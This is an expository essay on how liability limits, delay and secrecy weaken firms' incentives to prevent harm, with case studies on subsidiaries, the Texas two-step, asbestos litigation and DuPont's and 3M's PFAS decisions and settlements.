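The analysis so far covers firms that are solvent when they decide how much care to take. A firm already heading for insolvency may have reason to take larger risks, a behavior economists call "gambling for resurrection".

Suppose a company has $100 million and expects to owe accident victims $150 million. If it carries on cautiously, the victims will get all of the $100 million and the owners will get nothing. The company could instead put the money into a venture with a 20% chance of returning $300 million and an 80% chance of returning nothing. The venture would lose $40 million on average, but it is worth $30 million to the owners because they would keep $150 million if it succeeded, after paying the victims in full. The victims' expected payment would drop from $100 million to $30 million.

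Owners who expect to lose the company anyway have nothing more to lose from another accident, so liability no longer gives them a reason to pay for precautions. The prospect of a large judgment for past harm may therefore make a company more dangerous.

Companies in trouble do not always behave this way. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) lists several studies that found this kind of risk-taking and several that did not. Managers may be more cautious than owners because they want to keep their jobs and reputations, and lenders often restrict what a struggling company can do. The paper's own evidence on pollution is more relevant to safety.

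### Parent companies and pollution

A parent company normally risks only what it has invested in a subsidiary. If the subsidiary cannot pay a judgment, the parent does not have to make up the difference. A large corporation with ample assets can therefore run its most dangerous plant through a subsidiary that has very few.

The US Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up. A cleanup costs $43 million on average. This liability is statutory, but like tort liability it applies after the harm. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site. Some held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to do so. Others required some abuse of the corporate form, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held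 that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

The ruling gave many parent companies new protection in roughly half the country and changed little in the rest. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two areas from 1994 to 2003, using data on almost 7,000 parents. They allowed for differences between parents and between chemicals, so in effect they compared plants in different areas that had the same owner or used the same chemical.

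Plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years. They also became 15% to 17% less likely to change their production processes to reduce pollution, for example by modifying equipment. Their output and employment did not detectably change, so the extra pollution seems to have come from weaker precautions rather than higher production. The increase was concentrated in financially weak subsidiaries, as Shavell's model predicts, and in plants whose parents were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Around the time of the Supreme Court hearing, shares in the parents most exposed to the decision rose by about 1% more than expected.

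This is some of the best evidence that companies respond to a limit on what they can lose. Judson Boomhower's research on Texas oil and gas drillers supports the same conclusion. Emissions rose where the law changed and not elsewhere. That difference isn't explained by the plants reporting their own emissions, or by the fact that nearly 85% of the plant and chemical records in Akey and Appel's data show no ground pollution. The effect is modest, perhaps because separate federal rules on waste disposal stayed in force. The study covers routine pollution, where managers know roughly what they are releasing, so it doesn't show how much a parent company would cut spending on precautions against an accident it had never experienced.

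The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a much larger figure, a 39% increase in toxic emissions with each extra layer of corporate hierarchy. This is only a correlation, and groups with dirtier businesses may have more layers for other reasons, such as a history of acquisitions.

### Handing the danger to someone else

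A company can also have a separate, smaller firm do the dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that companies have most reason to do this when the damages will be large and the disease will appear long after exposure, because the delay gives them time to arrange their affairs. They tested this by studying how small firms entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) reports that Ringleb and Wiggins found a 20% increase in the number of small corporations and attributed it to large companies outsourcing risky operations. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, likewise found that where employees worked with hazardous materials, companies did less of the production chain themselves and small firms did more.

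Later evidence is less clear. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and organizational choice*, found that oil companies contracted out less after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska and an increase in liability for spills. Brooks's explanation starts from Shavell's model. A contractor with few assets takes too little care and so causes more accidents, and the company that hired it may bear some of the cost. Alberini and Austin, in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, examined toxic releases in US states that had adopted strict liability for pollution. They concluded that small firms, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, but that their number had not necessarily grown.

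Counting small firms is a weak test of whether companies outsource to avoid liability, since they outsource for many reasons. The oil industry's response suggests that companies move hazardous work to small firms only when the liability moves with it. If courts can still hold the hiring company liable, it has reason to avoid careless contractors.

Firms can also put their assets out of victims' reach without moving the work. Che and Spier describe New York taxi owners in the 1990s who carried minimal insurance, divided their fleets into companies with two or three cabs each, and borrowed heavily against their medallions, city licences then worth about $275,000 each. A man permanently disabled in a taxi accident won a $3.2 million jury award but eventually settled for $132,000.

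Borrowing protects an owner because a lender with a claim on a particular asset gets paid before accident victims do. In Che and Spier's example, an owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion and earns $200 from the business, with a 10% chance of doing $1,000 of damage. If victims were paid before the lender, they could collect $500 after an accident. When the lender is paid first, they get only $200, and the owner's business is worth $30 more.

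Paying victims before lenders would not necessarily improve safety. The lender would charge more interest to cover its added risk, which would leave the owner with $167 to lose in an accident instead of $200. For a given loan, the owner therefore takes more care when the lender is paid first. But giving lenders priority also leads owners to borrow too much, so Che and Spier propose capping the amount for which lenders have priority.

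### The Texas two-step

Taxi owners arranged their finances before most of the accidents happened. A large company can try something similar after the claims have arrived, using a Texas law that lets it split into two companies and choose which gets the assets and which gets the debts. The company with the debts then files for bankruptcy, which pauses the lawsuits against it and may allow a judge to impose one settlement on all the claimants. Lawyers call this the Texas two-step. Several companies have tried it with asbestos claims, but the best-known example is Johnson & Johnson, which faced lawsuits alleging that its talcum powder caused cancer.

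In October 2021, Johnson & Johnson put its talc liabilities into a new subsidiary, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. A federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in January 2023 because LTL was not in financial distress. Johnson & Johnson had promised to help it pay claims, a promise the court valued at about $61.5 billion. The promise was supposed to show that the company was not cheating its victims, but it also meant that LTL did not need bankruptcy. LTL filed again in April 2023, and a judge dismissed that case in July.

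Johnson & Johnson tried bankruptcy a third time in Texas in 2024, through another subsidiary, Red River Talc, which offered a settlement of about $9 billion. A bankruptcy judge rejected it in 2025, and the company chose to return to the ordinary courts instead of appealing. Chapman (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement to end marathon legal fight*, reported that in July 2026 the company agreed to pay $5.5 billion to settle the remaining ovarian cancer claims. The deal requires at least 95% of claimants to take part, and the first payment, of up to $3 billion, is due in 2027. Knauth (2026), in *J&J reaches sweeping talc deal that could end decade of litigation*, reported that the total could rise with the number of people who join.

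The lower figure does not show that claimants would have done better in bankruptcy. A week before the deal, a federal judge had ordered the plaintiffs to explain why their claims should survive when their witnesses could not directly link the company's talc to their cancers. The order weakened their position for a reason unrelated to the company's ability to pay.

Johnson & Johnson could always afford to pay these claims. Had the two-step worked, the company could have settled them through a subsidiary created for the purpose, and other companies could have expected to do the same. The courts have so far refused to allow it in this case, which leaves all the company's assets exposed. The attempts still delayed many trials, some for people with fatal cancers, and delay lowers the present value of whatever a company finally pays. The July settlement leaves out some claims, including those over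 mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs. In one such case, a Massachusetts jury found that Johnson & Johnson owed $1.9 million for causing a former talc user's mesothelioma, but not the user's death, according to Law360's *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer*.

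## What does a delay of decades do to the threat? The case of asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, and manufacturers once used it in products ranging from ship insulation to hair dryers. Breathing the fibres can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and mesothelioma, the cancer at issue in some of the Johnson & Johnson cases. White writes in *Asbestos and the Future of Mass Torts* that 20 to 40 years usually pass between exposure and diagnosis. A company that skipped a precaution in 1940 would therefore face most of the resulting lawsuits between 1960 and 1980, if it still existed and the victims could still sue.

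### Thirty years at 7%

In the earlier $500 million example, a firm able to pay in full bought a $1 million precaution because doing so cut its expected liability by $5 million. If the firm would not have to pay for 30 years and discounts future money at 7% a year, that saving is worth only about $0.66 million today ($5 million ÷ 1.07³⁰). The firm would then not buy the precaution, even though it could pay any judgment and would certainly lose in court.

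Skipping the precaution may be the right choice. If the injuries also occur 30 years from now, $1 million invested at 7% would grow to $7.6 million by then, which is more than the $5 million of harm that the precaution would prevent. A society that also discounts at 7% would prefer to invest the money elsewhere. The victims might disagree, since the returns go to the firm's shareholders.

Discounting distorts the choice when the firm's rate is higher than society's. If society discounts at 3%, preventing $5 million of harm in 30 years is worth about $2.06 million today, well above the cost of the precaution. A firm that discounts at 7% declines it, because the break-even rate is about 5.5%. If the injury is immediate and only the payment is delayed, discounting weakens the incentive even at society's rate, unless the court adds interest.

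The firm may also disappear. Suppose it discounts at 3%, as society does, but has a 3% chance each year of dissolving and leaving nobody to sue. It then has a 40% chance of lasting 30 years, which reduces the value of the saving to about $0.83 million. It therefore declines the precaution, even though the workers will fall ill whether or not the firm survives.

Managers may be even more short-sighted than their firms. Econlib (2004) quotes White's conclusion that managers who can raise profits for 20 years or more by using a dangerous substance are likely to ignore its eventual cost. Ashford describes the same choice for employers, who can pay to reduce a hazard now or pay compensation much later, when insurance will spread part of the cost across other employers.

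Delay also gives a company time to protect itself instead of its workers. The company can move dangerous tasks into other firms, as Ringleb and Wiggins argued. *Growing Out of Trouble* studied firms whose workers had handled newly identified carcinogens and found that these firms tended to buy large, unrelated businesses, especially if their finances were weak.

### Too late to sue, or too early

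Statutes of limitation generally give an injured person a year or two to sue. According to RAND, a research organisation that has studied asbestos litigation since the early 1980s, many state courts at first counted from the worker's first exposure, so the right to sue expired decades before the worker had any symptoms. Under that rule, a suit over any slow disease would fail, however good the evidence. Most states now count from when victims discover their injury, or should have discovered it.

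The new rule gave workers a reason to sue before they were ill. In many states, scarring on an X-ray counts as an injury even if the worker feels well, so the time limit for suing starts when the scarring is found. Tort law traditionally allows only one suit for each wrong. A worker with harmless scarring therefore had to sue at once and give up any later claim for cancer, or wait and perhaps lose the right to sue. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that the defendant might go bankrupt while the worker waited. By the late 1990s, over 90% of new claims were for conditions other than cancer, and most of those claimants were probably not yet impaired. Some courts now let people sue again if they develop cancer, or let them file a claim and leave it inactive until they become ill. Some also award the cost of medical monitoring.

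### When no victim can prove the cause

Suppose a company exposes 10,000 workers to a chemical that raises the number who develop a common cancer by 50%, from 200 to 300. Each patient can show only a one-third probability that the chemical was responsible, so all 300 lose under the traditional more-likely-than-not rule. A victim relying on statistics alone can win only if the exposure more than doubled the background risk.

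Lowering the standard of proof to 30% would make the company pay for all 300 cases, three times the harm it caused. Under the proportional rule described earlier, it would pay each patient a third of their loss, and the total would equal the harm it caused.

Asbestos victims had unusually good evidence that asbestos had caused their diseases. White describes a study of 370 insulation workers, 28 of whom died of lung cancer between 1963 and 1968, compared with an expected 2.5. That implies asbestos caused about nine in ten of those deaths. Another 28 workers died of asbestosis or mesothelioma, which hardly anyone gets without breathing asbestos. In total, 113 workers died, 88% more than the expected 60. If asbestos had caused the same number of extra deaths through a single common disease, each family could have shown only a 47% probability that asbestos was responsible, and would have lost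 because courts generally require more than 50%.

It was harder to establish whose asbestos had done the damage, since an insulator might handle a dozen companies' products in a career. Courts faced a similar problem with DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy, and made each manufacturer pay according to its share of the market. A company with 20% of sales pays 20% of every victim's loss, even if the victim's mother took a rival's pills, and over many cases its total payments roughly match the harm it caused. This works best when every company's product is equally dangerous, which was truer of DES than of asbestos goods. It also doesn't help the 300 cancer patients, who cannot show that the chemical made them ill at all.

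Courts required less proof from asbestos plaintiffs, who needed to show only that a defendant's products had been present where they worked. They often did so through a former colleague who remembered seeing the products. Families suing over lead paint got no such help and generally lost, because their walls had many layers of paint and they could not show which company's paint had poisoned them.

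### What the manufacturers knew

By the 1920s, doctors had identified asbestosis, and US and Canadian insurers had stopped selling life insurance to asbestos workers. Britain began regulating the industry in 1931. During the 1930s, the major American producers commissioned research that confirmed the danger and kept the results secret. Johns-Manville, the largest of them, medically examined its workers but did not tell those who had asbestosis, in order to limit compensation claims. Safer substitutes already existed for many uses. US asbestos consumption nevertheless rose from 100,000 metric tons in 1932 to 700,000 in 1951.

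The producers' own employees could not sue them because workers' compensation, a system of fixed payments, replaced lawsuits against employers. The producers had lobbied to keep the payments low and the conditions for receiving them strict. *Asbestos Disease Compensation* quotes a scholar, Larson, who concluded that the statutes were really meant to exclude slow and costly diseases. In 1969, Johns-Manville paid nearly $1 million to 285 employees with severe asbestosis, or about $3,500 each.

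People who installed the products for other employers could sue the manufacturers, but few succeeded before Clarence Borel. He installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He sued eleven manufacturers, then developed mesothelioma and died before the trial.

In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld the jury's verdict against the six companies still in the case. They had argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulators until about 1968. The court pointed to studies going back to the 1930s and held that a manufacturer must know what an expert would know and must test its own products. None of these companies had tested how their products affected insulators or warned them. The verdict rested on strict liability, but the court required warnings only about foreseeable dangers, which made the rule close to negligence.

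The court accepted that nobody could say which exposure had made Borel ill. Because every exposure can add to the damage, the court allowed the jury to find that each company had caused some of it. Each company was liable for the whole loss unless it could prove its own share. This applied even to two companies whose products Borel first used after 1962 and 1966 respectively.

The jury had put the damages at $79,436. Suppose a company deciding in 1936 whether to print a warning had expected to pay that sum 35 years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the payment would have been equivalent to about $7,400 in 1936, before the defendants divided it among themselves. A large producer could expect many such claims, but it could also expect that most victims would never sue.

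### Bankruptcies and new defendants

Lawyers filed another 25,000 suits in the decade after *Borel*. Time usually destroys evidence, but in these cases decades-old company files helped the plaintiffs by showing that producers had known of the danger and concealed it.

Johns-Manville, by then called Manville, filed for bankruptcy on 26 August 1982. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the company was still financially healthy but that the growing number of claims threatened to make it insolvent. It emerged from bankruptcy in 1988 and stayed in business, and a new trust took over the claims. Calhoun and Hiller defended this arrangement against the charge that it was a travesty of justice. They recognized that a large company can delay liability, and sometimes escape it, but that it may also be able to pay people who fall ill decades later.

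The Johns Manville trust received far more claims than anyone involved had expected. It had $2.2 billion and expected no more than 100,000 claims over three decades, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). By 1994 it had received about 230,000 and was proposing to pay 10% of each claim's value. Lederer (2005) told the US Senate that 558,104 people had filed claims by the end of 2002. In earlier Senate testimony, Austern (2002) gave forecasts of the eventual total that were 13 to 32 times the original maximum. Mesothelioma Hope's *Johns Manville*, a page that markets legal services, lists the trust's payment for mesothelioma as 5.1% of a scheduled $350,000, or $17,850. Experts made these errors when thousands of victims had already sued, so a manager in 1940 had little hope of estimating the liability correctly.

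Other producers followed Manville into bankruptcy. A 1994 federal law let them pass all present and future asbestos claims to trusts like Manville's. *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 60 of these trusts with nearly $37 billion in assets. By the end of 2010, trusts had paid about 3.3 million claims worth $17.5 billion, or about $5,300 per claim, although one victim can claim from several trusts.

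Each bankruptcy also sent lawyers looking for companies that could still pay. Under the "deep pockets" rule, which many states apply, a company responsible for a small part of the exposure could have to pay most of the damages. Plaintiffs sued Sears for selling products that contained asbestos, Gerber for owning factories that contained it, and 3M for making a respirator that failed to keep it out. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005), a summary of RAND's research, counted at least 8,400 defendants by the end of 2002, in 75 of the 83 industries in the government's classification. About 730,000 people had filed claims, and at least 73 companies named in many of them had gone bankrupt by mid-2004.

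Defendants and insurers had spent $70 billion on asbestos litigation by the end of 2002. Victims received 42% of it, 31% went to defence costs, and 27% went to the victims' lawyers and other expenses. These legal costs make litigation a poor way to compensate people, but they do not in themselves weaken deterrence, because a company that expects to be sued has reason to avoid its own legal fees as well as the damages.

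Plaintiffs filed 4,244 asbestos suits in 2025, up 5.8% from 2024 and the most since 2017, largely because of claims over talc, according to Legal Newsline (2026), which cites the consulting firm KCIC. Milliman, another consulting firm, estimates that plaintiffs name defendants 250,000 times or more each year and that 60% to 80% of these cases may end in dismissal. Most of the companies named may therefore never pay damages, though they still have to respond to each case. The Manville Trust settled 13,572 claims in 2024 for about $49.5 million, or roughly $3,600 each, according to *Johns Manville & Asbestos*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Motley Rice. *Asbestos Trust Funds*, by Simmons Hanly Conroy, another plaintiffs' firm, estimates that all the trusts together still had $30 billion in August 2026, but does not explain how it reached that figure.

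Some victims are still waiting for a trust to be set up. Georgia-Pacific put its asbestos liabilities into a subsidiary, Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy in 2017. Bloomberg Law's *Bestwall Asbestos Claimants Move to Appoint Bankruptcy Trustee* (2026) reports claimants' complaint that after eight and a half years Bestwall has shown no interest in agreeing a plan to pay them. Mesothelioma usually kills within two years of diagnosis. Mealey's *Asbestos Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Bestwall was still opposing an attempt by a dead victim's executor to resume a suit.

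### Why did companies stop using asbestos?

US asbestos consumption peaked at about 750,000 metric tons in 1973 or 1974 and fell to about 25,000 by 1994. The decline began soon after *Borel*, but also soon after the new federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set its first limits on asbestos in workplace air. *Courts as Policymakers* attributes the decline to both regulation and successful lawsuits.

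White gives lawsuits more of the credit because regulation was so weak. OSHA's 1976 limit still let a worker breathe 10 million fibres in a shift, and the agency did not tighten it until 1983. In 1991 a federal court overturned the Environmental Protection Agency's attempted ban. But producers had already taken asbestos out of many products by the late 1970s.

The comparison with Europe supports White. European regulation was weak too, and victims there rarely sued. In 1986 Britain had four times as many mesothelioma cases per person as the United States but a fifth as many asbestos claims, partly because a British plaintiff who lost had to pay the defendant's legal costs. European asbestos consumption declined more slowly, and exposure fell sharply only when countries began to ban asbestos in the 1990s. White also notes that mesothelioma death rates in 1998 were higher in Europe, at 1.85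 per 100,000 people against 1.0 in the United States. Those rates are weak evidence about the effect of lawsuits, since most of the people who died had breathed the fibres before *Borel*.

Publicity alone seems not to have been enough to curb asbestos use. Irving Selikoff's studies of sick insulators attracted wide attention in the 1960s, but consumption kept rising to its peak. Producers did react to changes in the law during that decade, when courts began to hold manufacturers strictly liable. They put mild warnings on insulation from 1964 and on sacks of fibre from 1969, before they had lost a major case.

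Lawsuits probably made American companies abandon asbestos sooner, perhaps by a decade or more if Europe is a fair guide. But they had this effect some 40 years after the producers learned of the danger. By 1975, tens of millions of Americans had already breathed the fibres, and companies could not undo that exposure.

### Who paid

The largest asbestos producers were the main targets of litigation through the 1980s, and RAND considers their responsibility for widespread exposure indisputable. The right companies therefore paid at first, but the managers who had hidden the research in the 1930s were mostly retired or dead. After the producers went bankrupt, more of the cost moved to companies that had played a small part. RAND argues that this shift undercuts deterrence, because executives who think liability has little to do with their own conduct have no reason to change it.

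Insurers also paid a great deal. Many states allow a victim to collect under any policy in force between first exposure and diagnosis. Two insurers each paid about $1 billion on small policies they had sold many years earlier to a distributor of asbestos insulation.

Employees who had no part in the original decisions also lost money. Joseph Stiglitz and colleagues, whose work RAND cites, estimated that asbestos bankruptcies had eliminated 52,000 to 60,000 jobs by September 2002. Workers at the bankrupt firms lost an average of more than $8,000 in pension savings because their plans held their employer's shares. Johns Manville is still in business. Berkshire Hathaway bought it in 2001, and it now has annual sales of more than $8 billion.

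## Did the makers of PFAS have reason to fear liability?

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are a family of more than 12,000 synthetic chemicals whose carbon and fluorine atoms bond unusually tightly. They resist heat, water and grease, so manufacturers put them in non-stick pans, stain-proof fabrics and the foam used on jet fuel fires. The tight bonds also mean that PFAS hardly break down in soil or water, and some build up in the body. As with asbestos, the diseases they cause can appear decades after exposure. But the makers' internal papers contain enough figures to work out whether the threat of liability should have changed one particular decision.

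The strongest evidence of harm concerns PFOA, also called C8, which DuPont used to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 2012, after a study of about 65,000 people living near the plant, an independent panel of scientists linked PFOA to six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. Later studies found that it also weakens the immune system and reduces male fertility. 3M, which supplied DuPont's PFOA, argues that PFAS are safe at the levels found in the environment, according to the Star Tribune's *3M makes $10.5B settlement in 'forever chemical' cases involving drinking water*. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nevertheless limits PFOA in drinking water to 4 parts per trillion.

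### What the companies knew

Companies have sold PFAS since the 1940s, but nobody publicly established that they were toxic until the late 1990s, according to *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023). The companies learned of the toxicity much earlier. 3M's researchers had found PFOA in fish by the 1970s, according to *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026, first circulated in 2017) uses documents that DuPont had to hand over in lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew.

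DuPont began buying PFOA in 1951. By the early 1960s, its chief toxicologist had found that the chemical enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits, and by the end of the 1970s the company knew that PFOA accumulated in the body. In 1981, 3M told DuPont that the fetuses of exposed rats had developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven of its workers and found similar defects in two. It moved women out of the PFOA unit but told neither the authorities nor the plant's neighbours.

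In 1984, DuPont employees quietly collected tap water near the plant and found PFOA in it. That May, the heads of DuPont's business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but the executives carried on, and DuPont more than doubled production. When 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOA, DuPont started making its own, and used it until 2013.

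### The price of an incinerator

According to the memo summarising the 1984 meeting, an incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales compared this cost with the harm the incinerator could have prevented and the penalties DuPont eventually paid, converting all three to their value in 1984.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from continuing to use PFOA | about $1.1 billion |
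| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 neighbours | $369 million |
| Penalties DuPont paid by 2017 | about $100 million |

The harm figure covers only the six diseases, with each death valued at $3.6 million. DuPont's penalties came to about $1.14 billion before discounting. In the mid-2000s, the company settled a class action over drinking water for $107 million, agreed to fund a health study and medical monitoring valued at about $350 million, and paid the EPA $16.5 million for withholding information. In 2017 it settled 3,500 injury suits for $671 million. Shapira and Zingales discounted these sums at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term US government debt in 1984.

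The incinerator's benefits to society far exceeded its $18.8 million cost, but shareholders would gain from buying it only if DuPont otherwise had more than a 19% chance of having to pay the $100 million in penalties.

Shapira and Zingales argue that the executives would have put the chance lower, because it took four strokes of luck to make DuPont pay. The Tennants, a farming family whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill, found their lawyer, Robert Bilott, through a family connection. Bilott normally defended chemical companies and knew how to search their files. DuPont's lawyers had written candid emails without realising that plaintiffs could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let exposed people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill. Finally, Bilott's team spent $70 million of the class-action settlement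 on the health study, paying residents $400 each to take part. If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four happening was about 6%.

### Does the result hold up?

The 6% figure is the chance that DuPont would be held liable in exactly this way. Another lawyer or a disgruntled employee might have exposed the pollution instead, and the emails and the health study mainly increased what DuPont had to pay. Better evidence that a company could expect to keep such a secret comes from 1991, when the EPA offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that reported risks late and received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years.

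Shapira and Zingales's estimate of the harm is also less cautious than they suggest. They assume 140 extra cases of thyroid disease a year, or about 3,900 by 2012, yet they report that only 3,500 residents had been diagnosed with any of the six diseases by then. But even if the true harm were a tenth of their estimate, the incinerator would still have been worth its cost to society.

The break-even probability depends more on the discount rate. Ten-year government debt yielded 13.5% in May 1984. At that rate, the penalties were worth about $43 million and the incinerator would have cost about $12 million, so DuPont would have broken even at a 27% chance of having to pay. An incinerator also could not have removed the PFOA that DuPont had released over the previous 33 years. If it had prevented only half of the penalties, the break-even probability would have risen from the original 19% to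 38%.

At the discount rate Shapira and Zingales use, $1 billion paid in 2017 was worth only about $46 million in 1984, so their shorthand figure of $100 million understates the effect of delay. DuPont's penalties were worth more per dollar because it paid over $470 million of them in the mid-2000s. If all the payments had come ten years sooner, the break-even chance would have been 7.4%. Courts can offset delay by adding interest to awards, but the Ohio law that applied to the injury suits made interest very hard to win.

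Later settlements weaken the result somewhat. DuPont and its successor companies agreed to pay about $1.2 billion to water systems in 2023 and $875 million to New Jersey in 2025. Even if all of this resulted from the 1984 decision and was paid at once, it would add only about $50 million in 1984 value and lower the break-even chance to about 13%. Most of the money is for pollution in other places, which an incinerator in West Virginia would not have prevented.

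None of this proves that the executives made such a calculation. The 1984 memo records a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard, though it left out important evidence. Shapira and Zingales cite an internal description of PFOA as the company's "number one legal issue", but they date it to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another. Still, their figures show that even executives who foresaw the penalties exactly would have had little reason to buy the incinerator if they cared only about shareholders.

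### What secrecy was worth

Hiding a danger makes a successful suit less likely and delays any payment. Suppose secrecy cuts DuPont's chance of paying $100 million from 50% to 10%. Secrecy is then worth $40 million, twice the cost of the incinerator. If courts doubled the penalty, it would be worth $80 million. Larger penalties therefore give a company more reason both to be careful and to hide what it knows.

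DuPont's lawyer ran workshops on what employees should avoid writing down. In 1991, when the company's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A company that pays for such a study may create evidence against itself, and its neighbours cannot sue over a chemical they don't know about.

Secrecy weakened regulation too. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep using existing chemicals unless the EPA had evidence of substantial risk, and the companies held most of the evidence. DuPont referred to PFOA by several names in its reports, which made the reports harder to connect. After its neighbours began to complain, DuPont and West Virginia's environmental regulator appointed a team that set the acceptable level in drinking water at 150 parts per billion, even though DuPont's own guideline had been 1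 part per billion. That is more than 37,000 times the EPA's current limit. The state official who signed the agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry it out.

Even an honest regulator might have struggled to assess the science. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* describes internal industry plans to "command the science" on PFAS. In 2003 a public relations firm proposed that DuPont hire leading experts, partly to keep them from working for plaintiffs.

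The threat of a bad reputation did little to deter DuPont either. Most of the victims lived near the plant and weren't DuPont's customers. Local newspapers depended on DuPont's advertising, and churchgoers shunned the Tennants. By the time the national press took an interest in 2003, 19 of the 29 people on DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched the coverage and found none that blamed the other ten. DuPont's chief executive for most of the 2000s later chaired Bank of America's board, and the bank cited his commitment to sustainability.

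Lawsuits eventually ended the secrecy. Bilott sent DuPont's documents to the EPA, journalists reported on them, and the publicity brought more victims forward. A judge also told DuPont that the jury would assume the files its toxicologist had destroyed were unfavourable to the company.

The health study also helped victims prove causation. In highly exposed communities, 2,100 people in 10,000 had high cholesterol, compared with 1,500 elsewhere. With those figures alone, a patient could show only a 29% chance that PFOA was responsible, which is too low under the usual rule. DuPont had agreed in the class settlement not to dispute that PFOA could cause any disease the panel linked to it, so victims only had to show that it had caused their own illness.

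### The bill so far

The largest PFAS settlements now involve 3M, which supplied the chemicals and also made firefighting foam.

| Year | Who pays | Who receives the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | DuPont and Chemours | 3,500 people in the Ohio Valley | $671 million |
| 2023 | 3M | Public water systems | up to $12.5 billion over 13 years |
| 2023 | DuPont, Chemours and Corteva | Public water systems | about $1.2 billion |
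| 2025 | 3M | New Jersey | up to $450 million over 25 years |
| 2025 | DuPont, Chemours and Corteva | New Jersey | $875 million over 25 years, plus cleanup |
| 2026 | 3M | Up to 120,000 people with injury claims | up to $7.35 billion over nine years |

The $1.2 billion figure comes from Clark Hill's *Ringing the Bell(wether)* (2023), and the terms of 3M's New Jersey settlement come from Scripps News. The New Jersey case began with contamination at Chambers Works, a former DuPont site. 3M (2025) says it stopped supplying PFAS to the site in 2001.

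No injury claim in the federal firefighting-foam litigation has reached a jury. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Urges 3M, Others to Soon Settle PFAS Injury Cases* (2025) reported that the judge wanted a settlement before the first trial, which was to concern kidney cancer and start that October. He cancelled the trial in August 2025. Tavrn, a legal technology company, counted 15,244 pending actions in July 2026.

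3M (2026) announced its settlement of the injury claims on 3 November. The company did not admit liability and can withdraw if too few claimants join (Boone, 2026, *3M agrees to pay more than $7 billion to settle 'forever chemical'*). It will pay $50 million this year and nothing in 2027 (Claims Journal, 2026, *3M Commits Nearly $7.4 Billion to Settle PFAS-Related Claims*). If 120,000 people take part, they will receive an average of about $61,000 before legal fees, compared with about $192,000 in the Ohio Valley settlement.

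These sums would have looked much smaller to a manager in 1984. 3M valued its water settlement at $10.3 billion after allowing for the delay in payment, and a 3M securities filing put the New Jersey deal at about $285 million. The injury settlement has a present value of $5.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *3M Agrees to a $7.35 Billion PFAS Injury Settlement Over Nine Years* (2026). A 3M manager in 1984 who foresaw every payment with certainty and discounted at 9.8% would have valued the three settlements, a bill of up to $20 billion, at about $390 million.

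### Chemours

In 2015, shortly before the first Ohio Valley injury trial, DuPont moved its Teflon business into a new company, Chemours, and gave the shares to DuPont's shareholders. Chemours took on the PFOA liabilities and promised to reimburse DuPont for them. Shapira and Zingales do not claim that PFOA was the main reason for the split, and the judge made clear that the split would not necessarily protect DuPont from the suits. It did allow DuPont to refer journalists' questions to Chemours.

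DuPont and Chemours shared the cost of the 2017 settlement equally. In 2019 Chemours sued DuPont, alleging that DuPont had drastically understated the liabilities it was handing over. According to Chemours, DuPont had put the maximum cost of the Ohio Valley suits at $128 million, less than a fifth of what they cost two years after the companies separated. A Delaware court dismissed the case because the companies had agreed to arbitrate such disputes.

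By then DuPont had merged with Dow and split up again, and the original DuPont company belonged to Corteva, a seed and pesticide company. In 2021 Chemours agreed to pay half of up to $4 billion in PFAS costs, and DuPont and Corteva agreed to pay the rest. The reorganisations have therefore not let DuPont's successors escape liability so far, but victims now depend partly on Chemours, which is much smaller than the company that made the 1984 decision.

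### Did the payments change what companies did?

In 2000, before any PFAS maker had paid a large settlement, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS. Large payments therefore cannot explain this first withdrawal. Shapira and Zingales attribute the announcement to a 3M employee who had reported concerns to the EPA.

DuPont gave up PFOA the year after the science panel reported. Litigation had paid for the panel, but regulation also mattered, because DuPont and seven other companies had promised the EPA in 2006 to phase out the chemical by 2015.

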